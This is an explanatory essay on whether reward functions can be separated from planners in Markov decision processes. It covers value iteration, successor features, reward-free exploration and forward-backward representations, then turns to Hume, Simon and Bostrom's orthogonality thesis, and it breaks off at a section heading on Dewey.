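# Can reward specification be separated from planning in decision-theoretic agents?

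## What does it mean to separate rewards from planning?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices in a partly random world. Operations researchers developed it in the 1950s for problems such as replacing machinery and mailing catalogues. It is now the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards. The model separates rewards from planning. A reward function assigns numbers to situations and actions to express what the agent should want. A planner is an algorithm that uses those numbers and a description of the world to work out how to act. To give the agent a new goal, an engineer changes the numbers and runs the algorithm again.

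Talk of "separating rewards from planning" combines three claims: that one planner can serve any reward, that a designer can write the right reward without knowing the environment or the planner, and that everything a designer wants of the agent fits into a reward. Only the first is a theorem, and it holds only under certain conditions. The separation is a convenient way to build agents, but its convenience doesn't show that competence and purpose are separate engineering problems, or that the people who decide what a machine is for need not understand how it plans.

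### The parts of the model

A delivery robot stands in a depot with a parcel for a customer. It can cross a garden, which takes two steps, or follow a corridor, which takes four. An MDP describes this with *states* (the depot, the garden, three stretches of corridor, the customer's door), *actions* (at the depot, enter the garden or enter the corridor; everywhere else, carry on) and *transition probabilities* $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Every move in this example always succeeds, though nothing below depends on that. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. States, actions and transition probabilities make up the *environment*.

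The *reward function* $R(s,a)$ gives a number for each state and action. The robot earns 10 for the step that reaches the customer and nothing for any other step. Once at the door, it stays there and earns nothing more. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the source of the reward in two ways. In its formal definition, the environment sends out a reward signal. In its general picture of an agent, the agent computes the reward by comparing its internal state with its goal. The difference doesn't affect planning, because the planner needs only the function $R$.

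The *return* is the sum of rewards along a course of events, with each step of delay shrinking a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

The reward for the first step is not discounted. With γ = 0.9, the garden route delivers on the second step and has a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9, while the corridor route delivers on the fourth step and has a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the process never ends, and it makes a reward worth more the sooner it arrives. At γ = 1, both routes would have a return of 10, and the planner would have no basis for choosing between them. At γ = 0, both would have a return of 0 from the depot, since neither delivers on the first step.

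A *policy* π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its *value function* $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from starting in $s$ and following π. At the depot, the garden policy has value 9 and the corridor policy 7.29. A *planner* is a procedure that takes an environment and a reward function and returns a policy, ideally one that no other policy beats from any state. The term implies that the procedure has an explicit model of the environment. Murphy notes that when an algorithm has only samples of what happened after each action, people tend to speak of learning instead.

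### Value iteration

With two routes anyone can compare the returns by hand. That stops working almost at once: twenty states with four actions each already allow about a trillion deterministic policies. Planners avoid the enumeration by means of an equation that bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman. Write $V^*(s)$ for the best value that any policy achieves from state $s$. Then

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

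The optimal value of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the value of the best action available there, where an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted optimal value of the state it leads to. $V^*$ is the only function that satisfies this Bellman optimality equation in every state, and an agent that always takes an action with the highest value behaves optimally.

Value iteration solves the equation by repeatedly updating a guess, which usually starts at zero for every state. In each sweep, the algorithm puts the current guess into the right-hand side for every state and takes the result as the new guess. When the values stop changing, it selects the maximising action in each state, and those actions are the policy. The sweeps for the robot are as follows. The last column shows a second version of the problem, in which entering the garden carries a penalty of 3. The penalty affects only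 the depot.

| Sweep | Garden | Corridor, 1st stretch | Corridor, 2nd stretch | Corridor, 3rd stretch | Depot, no penalty | Depot, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 7.29 |

The first sweep counts only immediate rewards, so the garden and the last stretch of corridor, each one step from the door, get a value of 10. On the second sweep, entering the garden from the depot becomes worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The value of delivering through the corridor moves back one stretch per sweep, shrinking by a tenth each time, and reaches the depot on sweep 4 as 7.29. Because this is less than 9, the planner returns the garden route.

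Now suppose the gardener complains, and the designer sets a reward of −3 on the action of entering the garden. The robot takes that action on its first step, so the penalty is not discounted and the garden route is worth −3 + 9 = 6. The designer runs value iteration again. The depot's value stays at 6 until the fourth sweep, when it rises to the corridor route's 7.29, and the planner returns that route. The designer changed one entry in the reward table without changing the algorithm. With a penalty of $p$, the garden route is worth 9 − $p$, so the planner switches to the corridor when $p$ exceeds 1.71.

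The same procedure would have worked for any other reward, and the proof shows why. Take two guesses, $V$ and $V'$, and apply one sweep to each. For any given action the term $R(s,a)$ appears in both results and cancels out of their difference, which leaves γ times an average of the differences between the guesses. Taking the maximum over actions cannot widen the gap. Now let one of the guesses be $V^*$ itself, which a sweep leaves alone, and write $e_k$ for the largest error in any state after $k$ sweeps. The result is the bound that Murphy gives for value iteration:

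$$e_{k+1} \le \gamma\, e_k$$

Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The robot's starting error is 10, so the inequality guarantees an error below 0.01 after 66 sweeps, though four are enough on a map this small. The rewards affect the size of the starting error but not the guaranteed rate at which it shrinks.

### Where the model came from

Bellman came to these problems in the summer of 1949 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, when a colleague suggested that he look at "multistage decision processes". *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (Dreyfus, 2002) collects the passages of his autobiography that tell the story. Bellman was intrigued to find that the answer was "a rule telling the decisionmaker what to do; a policy", rather than the numbers or functions of time he had expected. His *A Markovian decision process*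 (1957), which shares its name with the model, studied a recurrence that arose from the replacement of industrial equipment.

Ronald Howard came to Markov decision processes as a doctoral student at MIT, through a project on the retailer Sears, Roebuck's policy for mailing catalogues. *Comments on the Origin and Application of Markov Decision Processes* (Howard, 2002) describes a model with about 50 states and a transition each season. The reward for a transition was the marginal profit less the cost of the catalogues mailed. The transition probabilities came from a separate source, special runs of the Addressograph system that held customers' addresses. Value iteration on a vacuum-tube computer then combined the rewards and probabilities to find a policy. This policy differed from the one in use, and also from the one that maximised immediate return, because it weighed each mailing's effect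 on future seasons. The predicted gain was a few per cent of the operation's profitability, or several million dollars a year, and Howard reports that results from the full customer list closely matched the prediction.

The project left Howard suspecting that a more direct method existed, and he found one after about six months. Policy iteration, which he published in *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960), starts from any policy, computes its value exactly by solving a set of linear equations, switches each state to the action that looks best given those values, and repeats until nothing changes. If the robot starts on the corridor policy with no penalty in force, the depot is worth 7.29, but the garden is worth 10, so entering it would yield 9. The algorithm switches to entering the garden, and the next round finds nothing to improve. Policy iteration takes the same inputs as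 value iteration and reaches the same optimal values, so an engineer can replace the planner and keep the reward as easily as the reverse.

### Value as a weighted sum of rewards

The Bellman equation mixes rewards and transitions together on every sweep, which somewhat hides how separate they are. Another way of writing a policy's value keeps them apart. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the expected discounted number of visits it makes to each state and action:

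$$x_\pi(s,a) = q_0(s,a) + \gamma\, q_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 q_2(s,a) + \cdots$$

where $q_t(s,a)$ is the chance that an agent following π, after $t$ steps, is in state $s$ and takes action $a$.

Under the garden policy, the robot enters the garden once, at the first step, so that action gets a weight of 1. Crossing from the garden to the door happens one step later and gets 0.9. Waiting at the door takes up all the remaining steps and gets 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. The weights add up to 10. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the total is 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, because at each step the agent is in some state taking some action. Some papers, including *TRAM* (2024), multiply the measure by 1 − γ so that it totals 1.

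A return adds up discounted rewards in order of time. Grouping the same terms by state and action gives

$$V_\pi = \sum_{s,a} x_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

where $V_\pi$ is the value from the starting state. For the garden policy with penalty $p$ that is 1 × (−$p$) + 0.9 × 10. For the corridor policy the visits are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, only the last of them earns anything, and the sum is 7.29. The weights contain no rewards, and the rewards contain nothing about the map. With episodes of fixed length the formula survives almost unchanged, with a separate count of visits for each time step, as *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) sets out.

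For a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward. Doubling every reward doubles every policy's value, so their ranking stays the same. Raising the garden penalty by 1 lowers each policy's value by its discounted number of visits to the garden entrance, which is 1 for the garden policy and 0 for the corridor policy.

This also gives an exact account of what the environment contributes. Visits have to balance: the discounted visits to a state equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the visits that flow in from elsewhere,

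$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s,a)$$

with μ the distribution over starting states. Every policy's occupancy measure satisfies these equations. Conversely, any non-negative $x$ that satisfies them belongs to some policy, and dividing each entry by the total for its state recovers the probabilities with which that policy acts. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) takes the correspondence from Martin Puterman's textbook on MDPs. The equations are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows. $R$ appears nowhere in its description.

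Planning then means finding the highest point of a fixed shape, where the environment determines the shape and the reward determines which way is up. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) fixes a "reward-free MDP", writes down its polytope once, and associates each reward with the set of points that are optimal for it. The robot's polytope is a line segment. One end is the garden policy, the other is the corridor policy, and the points between are policies that toss a weighted coin at the depot. The garden end is higher if the penalty is below 1.71, and the corridor end is higher if it is above 1.71. At exactly 1.71 the segment is level, so all of these policies are equally good.

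The value of the best policy, however, is not linear in the penalty, even though the value of each fixed policy is. As the penalty $p$ grows, the best available value is 9 − $p$ until it falls to 7.29, where it stays. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1.7 does not change the robot's behaviour, but raising it from 1.7 to 1.72 makes the robot switch routes. A small error in the reward may therefore do no harm or may send the robot down the other route, and the size of the error alone does not determine which.

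The discount factor γ makes the separation slightly less clean. Occupancy measures depend on γ, and so does the shape they form, so *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* lists γ as part of the reward-free MDP. One standard interpretation supports this: a discount factor of γ is equivalent to a 1 − γ chance that the interaction ends at each step, which is a fact about the world. But Murphy, who gives that interpretation, also treats γ as the designer's choice, like the reward, and says it should reflect the behaviour the designer wants. If the penalty stays at 3 and γ drops to 0.7, the garden route is worth −3 + 7 = 4 and the corridor 3.43, so the robot takes the garden route again, with the same map and reward function. Where γ expresses impatience, it seems right to count it as part of the goal, though the planner takes it as an input in either case.

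### Three claims

*Interchangeability* is the claim that the same planner works unchanged for any reward function. A counterexample would be a reward for which the planner returned an inferior policy or had to be rewritten. For value iteration on a finite MDP with γ below 1, the cancellation of $R$ in the proof above rules this out. The proof does not address the size of the state space. The time exact planning takes often grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in each state; thirty on-off features give more than a billion states. Practical planners therefore approximate, and an approximation that works well for one reward may work badly for another. So although interchangeability is a theorem about exact planners, it is an empirical claim about approximate ones and has to be checked case by case.

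*Independence* is the claim that a designer can write the right reward without knowing the environment or the planner. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the idea its best-known wording when they called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes this line in its introduction to inferring rewards from behaviour. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list a version of the idea as a presupposition, which seems accurate because it does not follow from the Bellman equation.

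Refuting independence requires a single wish and two environments, or two planners, for which no one reward produces the right behaviour in both. The robot example seems to meet this standard but does not. Suppose a designer who wants the robot to stay out of the garden sets a penalty of 3, which is enough until builders lengthen the corridor from four steps to six. The corridor route is then worth 5.90 and the garden route is still worth 6, so the robot crosses the garden. The choice of 3 evidently depended on the map. But if the designer wants the robot kept out however long the corridor is, a penalty of 10 would work in both buildings. And if 3 accurately reflects how much the damage to the grass matters, then crossing the garden is the correct decision in the longer building.

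*Sufficiency* is the claim that a designer can express everything they want of the agent in the reward. Its usual form is the reward hypothesis, that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. A requirement would count against sufficiency if every possible reward made some forbidden policy at least as good as the permitted ones. Suppose the designer wants the robot to choose its route by tossing a fair coin at the depot, so that the garden's owner and the corridor's tenants share the nuisance equally. By linearity, the value of the coin-toss policy is the average of the values of the two routes, so it can never exceed both. Any reward that makes the coin toss optimal therefore makes "always the garden" optimal as well. A defender of sufficiency may reply that the designer should record past deliveries in the state and reward an even balance between them.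 That may well work, but it changes the states and so the environment, whereas sufficiency is the claim that changing the reward is enough.

These three claims can fail separately. If each building had a suitable reward but no single reward suited them all, sufficiency would hold but independence would not. Interchangeability can hold fully even when the other two fail. Howard's algorithm would have run on any figures that Sears supplied, so the fact that it ran was no evidence that the firm wanted only profit less mailing costs from its catalogue. In passages that Dreyfus reprints, Bellman observes that the control theory of his day tacitly assumed a known objective, and that for the problems of society "we don't even know how to make our objectives reasonably precise".

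## How much planning can be done before the reward is known?

Value iteration works for any reward, but it has to start over whenever the reward changes, even if the map stays the same. Several methods do part of this work before the reward is known. They are the best technical evidence for interchangeability, and they also show the tradeoffs it involves.

### Storing visits instead of values

Three rooms stand in a row. From each room an agent can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. On every step it collects the reward of the room it is in. Take γ = 0.9 and the policy of always going right. From room 1, the agent spends one step there, one in room 2 (which counts for 0.9) and all the rest in room 3 (which count for 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1). The full table of discounted visits is:

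| Starting room | Visits to room 1 | Visits to room 2 | Visits to room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each row is an occupancy measure over the rooms. Peter Dayan introduced the table to reinforcement learning in 1993 as the *successor representation*. Touati and Ollivier (2021) point out in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* that the same object was already known in Markov chain theory as the fundamental matrix.

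As before, value is visits multiplied by rewards. With the visits in a table $M_\pi$ and the rewards in a list $r$, one multiplication gives the value from every room:

$$V_\pi = M_\pi\, r$$

A reward of 1 in room 3 and nothing elsewhere gives values of 8.1, 9 and 10. Rewards of 2, 5 and −1 give −1.6, −4 and −10. Neither calculation needs any sweeps. The agent can also learn the table without a map, because visits obey a Bellman equation. The visits from a room are one visit to that room plus γ times the visits from the next. Any algorithm that learns values from experience can therefore learn visits to room 3, for example, by treating "being in room 3" as the reward.

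Going right is clearly a bad policy under the rewards 2, 5 and −1, but the table doesn't show a better one, because it only covers the visits made under that policy and a different policy has different visits. Evaluating a fixed policy is therefore much easier than finding the best one. Evaluation takes a single multiplication, while optimisation means comparing the results for every policy, each with its own table, and even three rooms allow eight deterministic policies.

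### Combining old policies

A table with a column for every state soon becomes too large. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the states with a short list of features φ, such as the number of units of each product that a factory turns out on a given step. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r = \phi \cdot w$, where the weights $w$ might be the products' current prices. The *successor features* $\psi_\pi(s,a)$ are the expected discounted totals of each feature after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following π from then on. The value of that action is

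$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \psi_\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

When prices change, the factory keeps ψ and replaces $w$.

Successor features alone only evaluate old policies. To get a new policy, Barreto and colleagues use *generalised policy improvement*. The agent stores successor features for several policies, computes each policy's action values under the new weights, and in each state takes the action with the highest value under any of the policies. They prove that, if the stored values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state.

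The resulting policy can be much better than any of the stored ones. Suppose the agent has stored "always go right" and "always go left", and the new reward is 1 in the middle room only. Starting from the middle, each policy collects that reward once and is worth 1. But stepping left and then going right brings the agent back through the middle, which is worth 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. Generalised policy improvement finds both this step and the step back, so the agent moves in and out of the middle room forever. This earns 5.26, which is optimal for an agent that cannot stand still there.

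Now suppose the agent has stored only "always go right", and the rewards are 1 in room 1 and 0.1 in room 3. In room 3, going right forever is worth 1, while stepping left once and then going right again is worth 0.91, so the agent stays in room 3. Walking to room 1 and staying there would have been worth 8.2. The agent misses this plan because the method considers only one step away from a stored policy, and reaching room 1 takes two steps left.

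A second theorem limits this kind of loss. With exact successor features the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\; \phi_{\max}\, \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the feature list and the last factor is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights for which the agent has stored an optimal policy. If "always go right" was the stored solution for a reward of 1 in room 3, the bound comes to 26.9, in a problem where no policy can earn more than 10. The theorem has content only when the new task resembles an old one.

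Barreto and colleagues tested the method on 250 tasks in a simulated building of four rooms, with objects of three classes to collect or avoid. They drew new rewards for the classes every 20,000 steps. Their agent's average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies, and that method's return was roughly double that of ordinary Q-learning. In a second test, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions also improved on the other 8.

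### Exploring without a reward

Successor features require experience of the environment, and experience gathered while pursuing one reward may miss states that matter for another. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that first explores without any reward. It then receives a reward function and must compute a near-optimal policy from the data it already has.

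In the first phase, the algorithm sets its own reward for each state and time step, 1 for being in that state at that time and 0 otherwise, and runs an existing learning algorithm to find policies that reach the state then. It then collects data by following policies chosen at random from those it found, and estimates the transition probabilities by counting. States that every policy is very unlikely to reach may stay unexplored, since they can hardly affect any return. In the second phase, any standard planner, such as value iteration, runs on the estimated probabilities. With high probability, the same data suffice for any number of rewards, even if an adversary picks each one after seeing the earlier results.

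Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode and ε the shortfall in return that the designer will tolerate. Ignoring constants, logarithms and lower-order terms, the algorithm needs $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can give the same guarantee with fewer than about $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, close the gap for environments whose transition probabilities may vary from step to step. Their lower bound has $H^3$ and matches the best existing algorithms, which gives a fairly complete price list for small ε:

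| What the learner knows about the reward while exploring | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| The reward itself | $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ |
| A limited class that contains it | $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ |
| Nothing | $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$ |

If the agent knows nothing about the reward, the number of episodes it needs grows by a factor of roughly the number of states. With a thousand states, it needs on the order of a thousand times as many.

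In the construction behind the lower bound, an action leads from one state to many others with nearly equal probabilities. If the learner knows the reward, it needs only one number for that action, the average value of the next state. If the reward could be anything, small errors in the individual probabilities matter, because some reward will assign high value to exactly the states whose probabilities the learner has misjudged. The factor arises because the learner must then learn the whole distribution, which has about $S$ entries.

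The middle row of the table is perhaps the more useful one. The extra factor disappears for a "limited class" of rewards, even though the size of that class may grow polynomially with $S$, $A$ and $H$. So most of the data is needed to be right about *every* reward at once, and a designer with even a long list of candidate goals can do without it. Structure in the environment also helps. When a known set of $d$ features describes the transitions, *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) gives a lower bound proportional to $dH^2/\epsilon^2$, which does not depend on the number of states.

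### Planning before the reward arrives

After reward-free exploration the agent still has to plan for each reward. Touati and Ollivier moved the planning forward as well. Their *forward-backward representation* consists of two learned functions, $F$ and $B$. The function $B$ gives each state and action a list of $d$ numbers. Adding up these lists, each multiplied by its reward, condenses a whole reward function into one list:

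$$z = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, B(s,a)$$

Each $z$ has its own policy $\pi_z$, which in each state takes the action that maximises $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$. Training adjusts $F$ and $B$ until $F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s',a')$ equals the discounted number of visits to $(s',a')$ when the agent takes $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi_z$. This training uses no reward from the environment.

Once someone supplies a reward $r$, we can compute its $z$. As in the three rooms, multiplying visits by rewards gives the action values of $\pi_z$. The rewards combine with $B$ to form $z$, so these values equal $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$. The policy $\pi_z$ picks the action that maximises this quantity, so it always takes the best action according to its own values, as the Bellman optimality equation requires. It is therefore optimal for $r$, with no further optimisation needed after the reward is known.

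Perfect training is possible in a finite environment, but only if $d$ is at least the number of state-action pairs. For three rooms and two actions, that means six numbers, as many as in the original reward function. Touati and Ollivier used far fewer numbers relative to the size of their environments. With $d$ around 100, their agent learned to reach chosen positions in the video game *Ms. Pacman* from screen images, and at its best dimension it matched an agent trained specifically to reach goals. It also handled tasks that the goal-trained agent could not be given after training, such as reaching a target while avoiding forbidden places. Any part of a reward that $B$ does not capture is treated as zero. In a small maze with $d = 25$, the condensed reward was blurred and the agent often stopped right next to its goal.

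*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that if $d$ is smaller than the number of state-action pairs, the errors in the predicted optimal action values are arbitrarily large for some rewards. When states are continuous, as they are for any robot, no finite $d$ is enough, and a bigger neural network doesn't help. The theorem about all rewards therefore holds only when the representation saves little space, and the case for practical systems rests on results for the rewards people have tried.

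### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers call an agent *zero-shot* if it can act on a new reward without further training. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) describes successor features and forward-backward methods as the state of the art. A common test is ExORL, a collection of exploratory data from simulated bodies. The version in *ABI* (2026) has 20 tasks, which include making a two-legged walker stand, walk, run or spin, a cheetah run forwards or backwards, a quadruped jump, and a point trace a loop or a square.

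Zheng and colleagues report one of the clearer gains. In the original method, $F$ depends on the policies and the policies depend on $F$, so training may not converge. Their *one-step* version learns the visits of a single fixed policy, the one that collected the data. In small test problems, its errors were 100,000 times smaller than the original's. Across eight domains with numerical states and two with images, zero-shot performance rose by 24% on average. This gain is relative, so it doesn't measure how close the agents came to optimal behaviour. *SUAF* (2026), which reproduces the test protocol, records that the code released by Zheng and colleagues uses a different network from the one listed in their paper.

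The gain came from planning less in advance. The one-step agent improves only once on the policy that gathered the data, whatever reward it is given. One improvement does not guarantee an optimal policy. In the three rooms, improving once on "always go right" left the agent in room 3 with a return of 1, when 8.2 was possible. Stable training apparently mattered more on these benchmarks than a guarantee of optimality.

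*BFM-Zero* (2025) applies the same ideas to physical robots. It trains a forward-backward policy in simulation and transfers it to real humanoids. An operator can then prompt the policy with a reward, a target pose or a motion to follow. For tasks that the zero-shot policy handles poorly, the system searches among its stored behaviours for a better one, so some planning still happens after the reward is known.

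Switching to a new reward also takes more than editing a table. In the protocol that *SUAF* follows, the agent trains on 5 million transitions of the walker, then needs 100,000 more, labelled with the new reward, to work out which policy to use. *TD-JEPA* (2025) chooses the policy by linear regression of the rewards on learned features. According to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), because such a regression tries to fit all states, it may fit the few with high rewards poorly, which can lead the agent to choose a worse policy. If nobody can supply labelled data, the agent has to find the rewards by trial and error, and *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) proposes trying the stored policies one by one.

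The training isn't entirely independent of rewards either. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the forward-backward method "pseudo reward-free" because it trains on sample values of $z$, each of which stands for a possible goal. Touati and Ollivier drew their samples from a bell curve, but they recommend using any prior knowledge of the likely rewards instead. They used some in *Ms. Pacman*, where they trained $B$ on the player's position alone because they only intended to reward positions.

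### What a limited agent gains by knowing its reward

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of that shortcut. It calls two models of an environment *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and value functions, if both produce the same Bellman updates. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will plan the same way with either model, even if one is inaccurate.

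For example, when no penalty is in force for the delivery robot, the garden and the third stretch of corridor have the same value on every sweep of value iteration, because both are one step from the customer's door. A model in which "enter the garden" leads to the third stretch of corridor is wrong about the building, but the planner computes the same values and policy from it, so the robot could drop the garden from its model and deliver just as well.

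Grimm and colleagues count how much freedom of this kind there is. If a model has to be right for $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent value functions, the set of transition models that qualify has dimension at most

$$S\,(SA - mk)$$

With 100 states, 4 actions and policies that cover every action ($m = 4$), the bound starts at 40,000. Each value function lowers it by 400, so after 100 of them only the true model is left. One value function therefore determines about $SA$ numbers, and all of them together determine $S^2A$. The same factor of $S$ separates a known reward from an unknown one in exploration, for the same reason. The actual saving will be smaller because a planner uses a sequence of value functions even for one reward, and a model has to be right for all of them.

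The saving matters when the agent cannot represent the true model. Grimm and colleagues restricted the capacity of learned models and compared training them to predict transitions as accurately as possible with training them to get the Bellman updates right for a chosen set of value functions. The second method gave better policies in a four-room maze and a game of catching a falling object, and its advantage was greatest when the models were most restricted. It also did better at balancing a pole on a cart, where the models were neural networks. Grimm and colleagues argue that the same principle explains part of the success of MuZero, a program that learns a model and uses it to plan in board and video games.

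The reduced model can produce the wrong plan when the reward changes. Suppose the gardener asks for a penalty of 3 on the step that crosses the garden. The garden route is now worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, so the robot should take the corridor, which is worth 7.29. But the robot never enters the garden in the reduced model, so the penalty has no effect when the designer adds it. Value iteration runs correctly but still gives the garden route a value of 9, and the robot crosses the garden.

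## Why keep goals apart from problem-solving, and why not?

Value iteration, successor features and reward-free exploration all take the reward from outside and don't change it. Long before there were planning programs, philosophers disagreed about whether practical reasoning takes its goals as given in the same way. The dispute matters to designers because it concerns whether they can decide what they want first and leave the rest to a machine.

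### From Hume to the General Problem Solver

David Hume gave the classic argument for separation in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He held that reason works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers facts, especially about causes, but that neither activity produces a motive. Knowing that the garden route is shorter will move a courier only if the courier cares about arriving early. Hume concluded that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He did let reason correct a desire when the thing desired doesn't exist or the chosen means won't work, and a planner with a better map can make both corrections.

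The argument depends on the premise that a belief cannot motivate anyone by itself, and many philosophers make an exception for moral beliefs. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which 41% of specialists in metaethics favoured internalism and 45% favoured the opposite view. Strong internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motive to do it. Dung replies that this only settles what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Most strong internalists accept that a professor could lecture brilliantly on ethics and feel no inclination to act well, but they deny that such a person is really making moral judgements. A machine could likewise give correct answers to moral questions and act for some other end.

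Herbert Simon brought Hume's picture into artificial intelligence. In the late 1950s he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that took a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible operations. It looked for a difference between the current situation and the goal, then for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If the operation wasn't yet possible, making it possible became a subgoal. Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car has a flat battery, so the parent needs a repair shop. The user supplies the original goal, and planning produces only the subgoals.

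Later planners kept this arrangement. In PDDL, a common input language for planners since 1998, the actions go in one file and the starting state and goal in another, so the same planner can route lorries or schedule machines. The General Problem Solver was not fully independent of its tasks, however. For each new kind of problem, the user also had to supply some knowledge of how to solve it, in the form of a table that matched differences to operations and a ranking of the differences by difficulty.

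The obvious practical benefit of keeping the goal separate is reuse, but it also makes inspection easier. A reviewer can read a reward function and object to it, but can't read a policy that covers a billion states. The reviewer still needs to see what the planner does with the reward, because a penalty of 3 for entering the garden keeps the robot out only if the alternative route through the corridor is short enough.

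Simon also saw a political benefit in the separation. His *Administrative Behavior* (1947) divides the premises of a decision into values and facts, so that elected bodies can answer for the values and expert administrators for the facts. An AI project can divide responsibility in the same way, with one group accountable for the objective and another for the planner. Yet Simon conceded in the same book that people can rarely separate means from ends completely, because the means are seldom neutral in value. He proposed comparing whole courses of action by all their consequences instead. An MDP does this, since $R(s,a)$ can reward or penalize any step along the way as well as reaching the goal.

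### What the orthogonality thesis claims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) turned the separation into a claim about all possible minds. His *orthogonality thesis* is that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A brilliant agent might, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. The thesis allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the thesis, excludes goals so complex that the agent would need five years to check them each time.

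Hume's theory supports the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis could survive without it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. He also grants that some goals may be irrational in a richer sense. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and such a man could still be an excellent planner.

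Orthogonality holds for small problems because value iteration provably works for any reward, so every reward has an agent that pursues it perfectly. Dung sees a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, where engineers can train a system to excel at nearly any reward that isn't too sparse. He leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks from an arbitrary reward.

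The orthogonality thesis is that any goal can, in principle, be combined with any level of skill. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on AI risk wrongly infer stronger claims from this possibility, and so overstate the chance of hostile AI. Designers can make a different mistake, which is to infer from the thesis that they can write down the goal separately from the skill.

A robot without a reward function or a planner shows why the second statement doesn't follow. Suppose it contains only a list of states with an action for each. Every reward has an optimal list, so perfect competence is compatible with any goal, and orthogonality holds for robots of this type. But none of these robots contains a goal that anyone could edit. The list that begins "at the depot, enter the corridor" is optimal for a garden penalty of 2, for a penalty of 10, and for a reward for calling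 on the corridor's tenants, so a designer can't tell from the list which of these was intended. To give the robot a goal that requires a different route, the designer has to compute a new list.

Even if an agent's goal is kept separate from its planning, someone must be able to state that goal. Bostrom warns in a footnote that his orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal, even for someone who knows how to build the intelligence. The arguments against separation mostly concern the difficulty of stating the goal and giving it to the agent.

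### Dewey on the price of means

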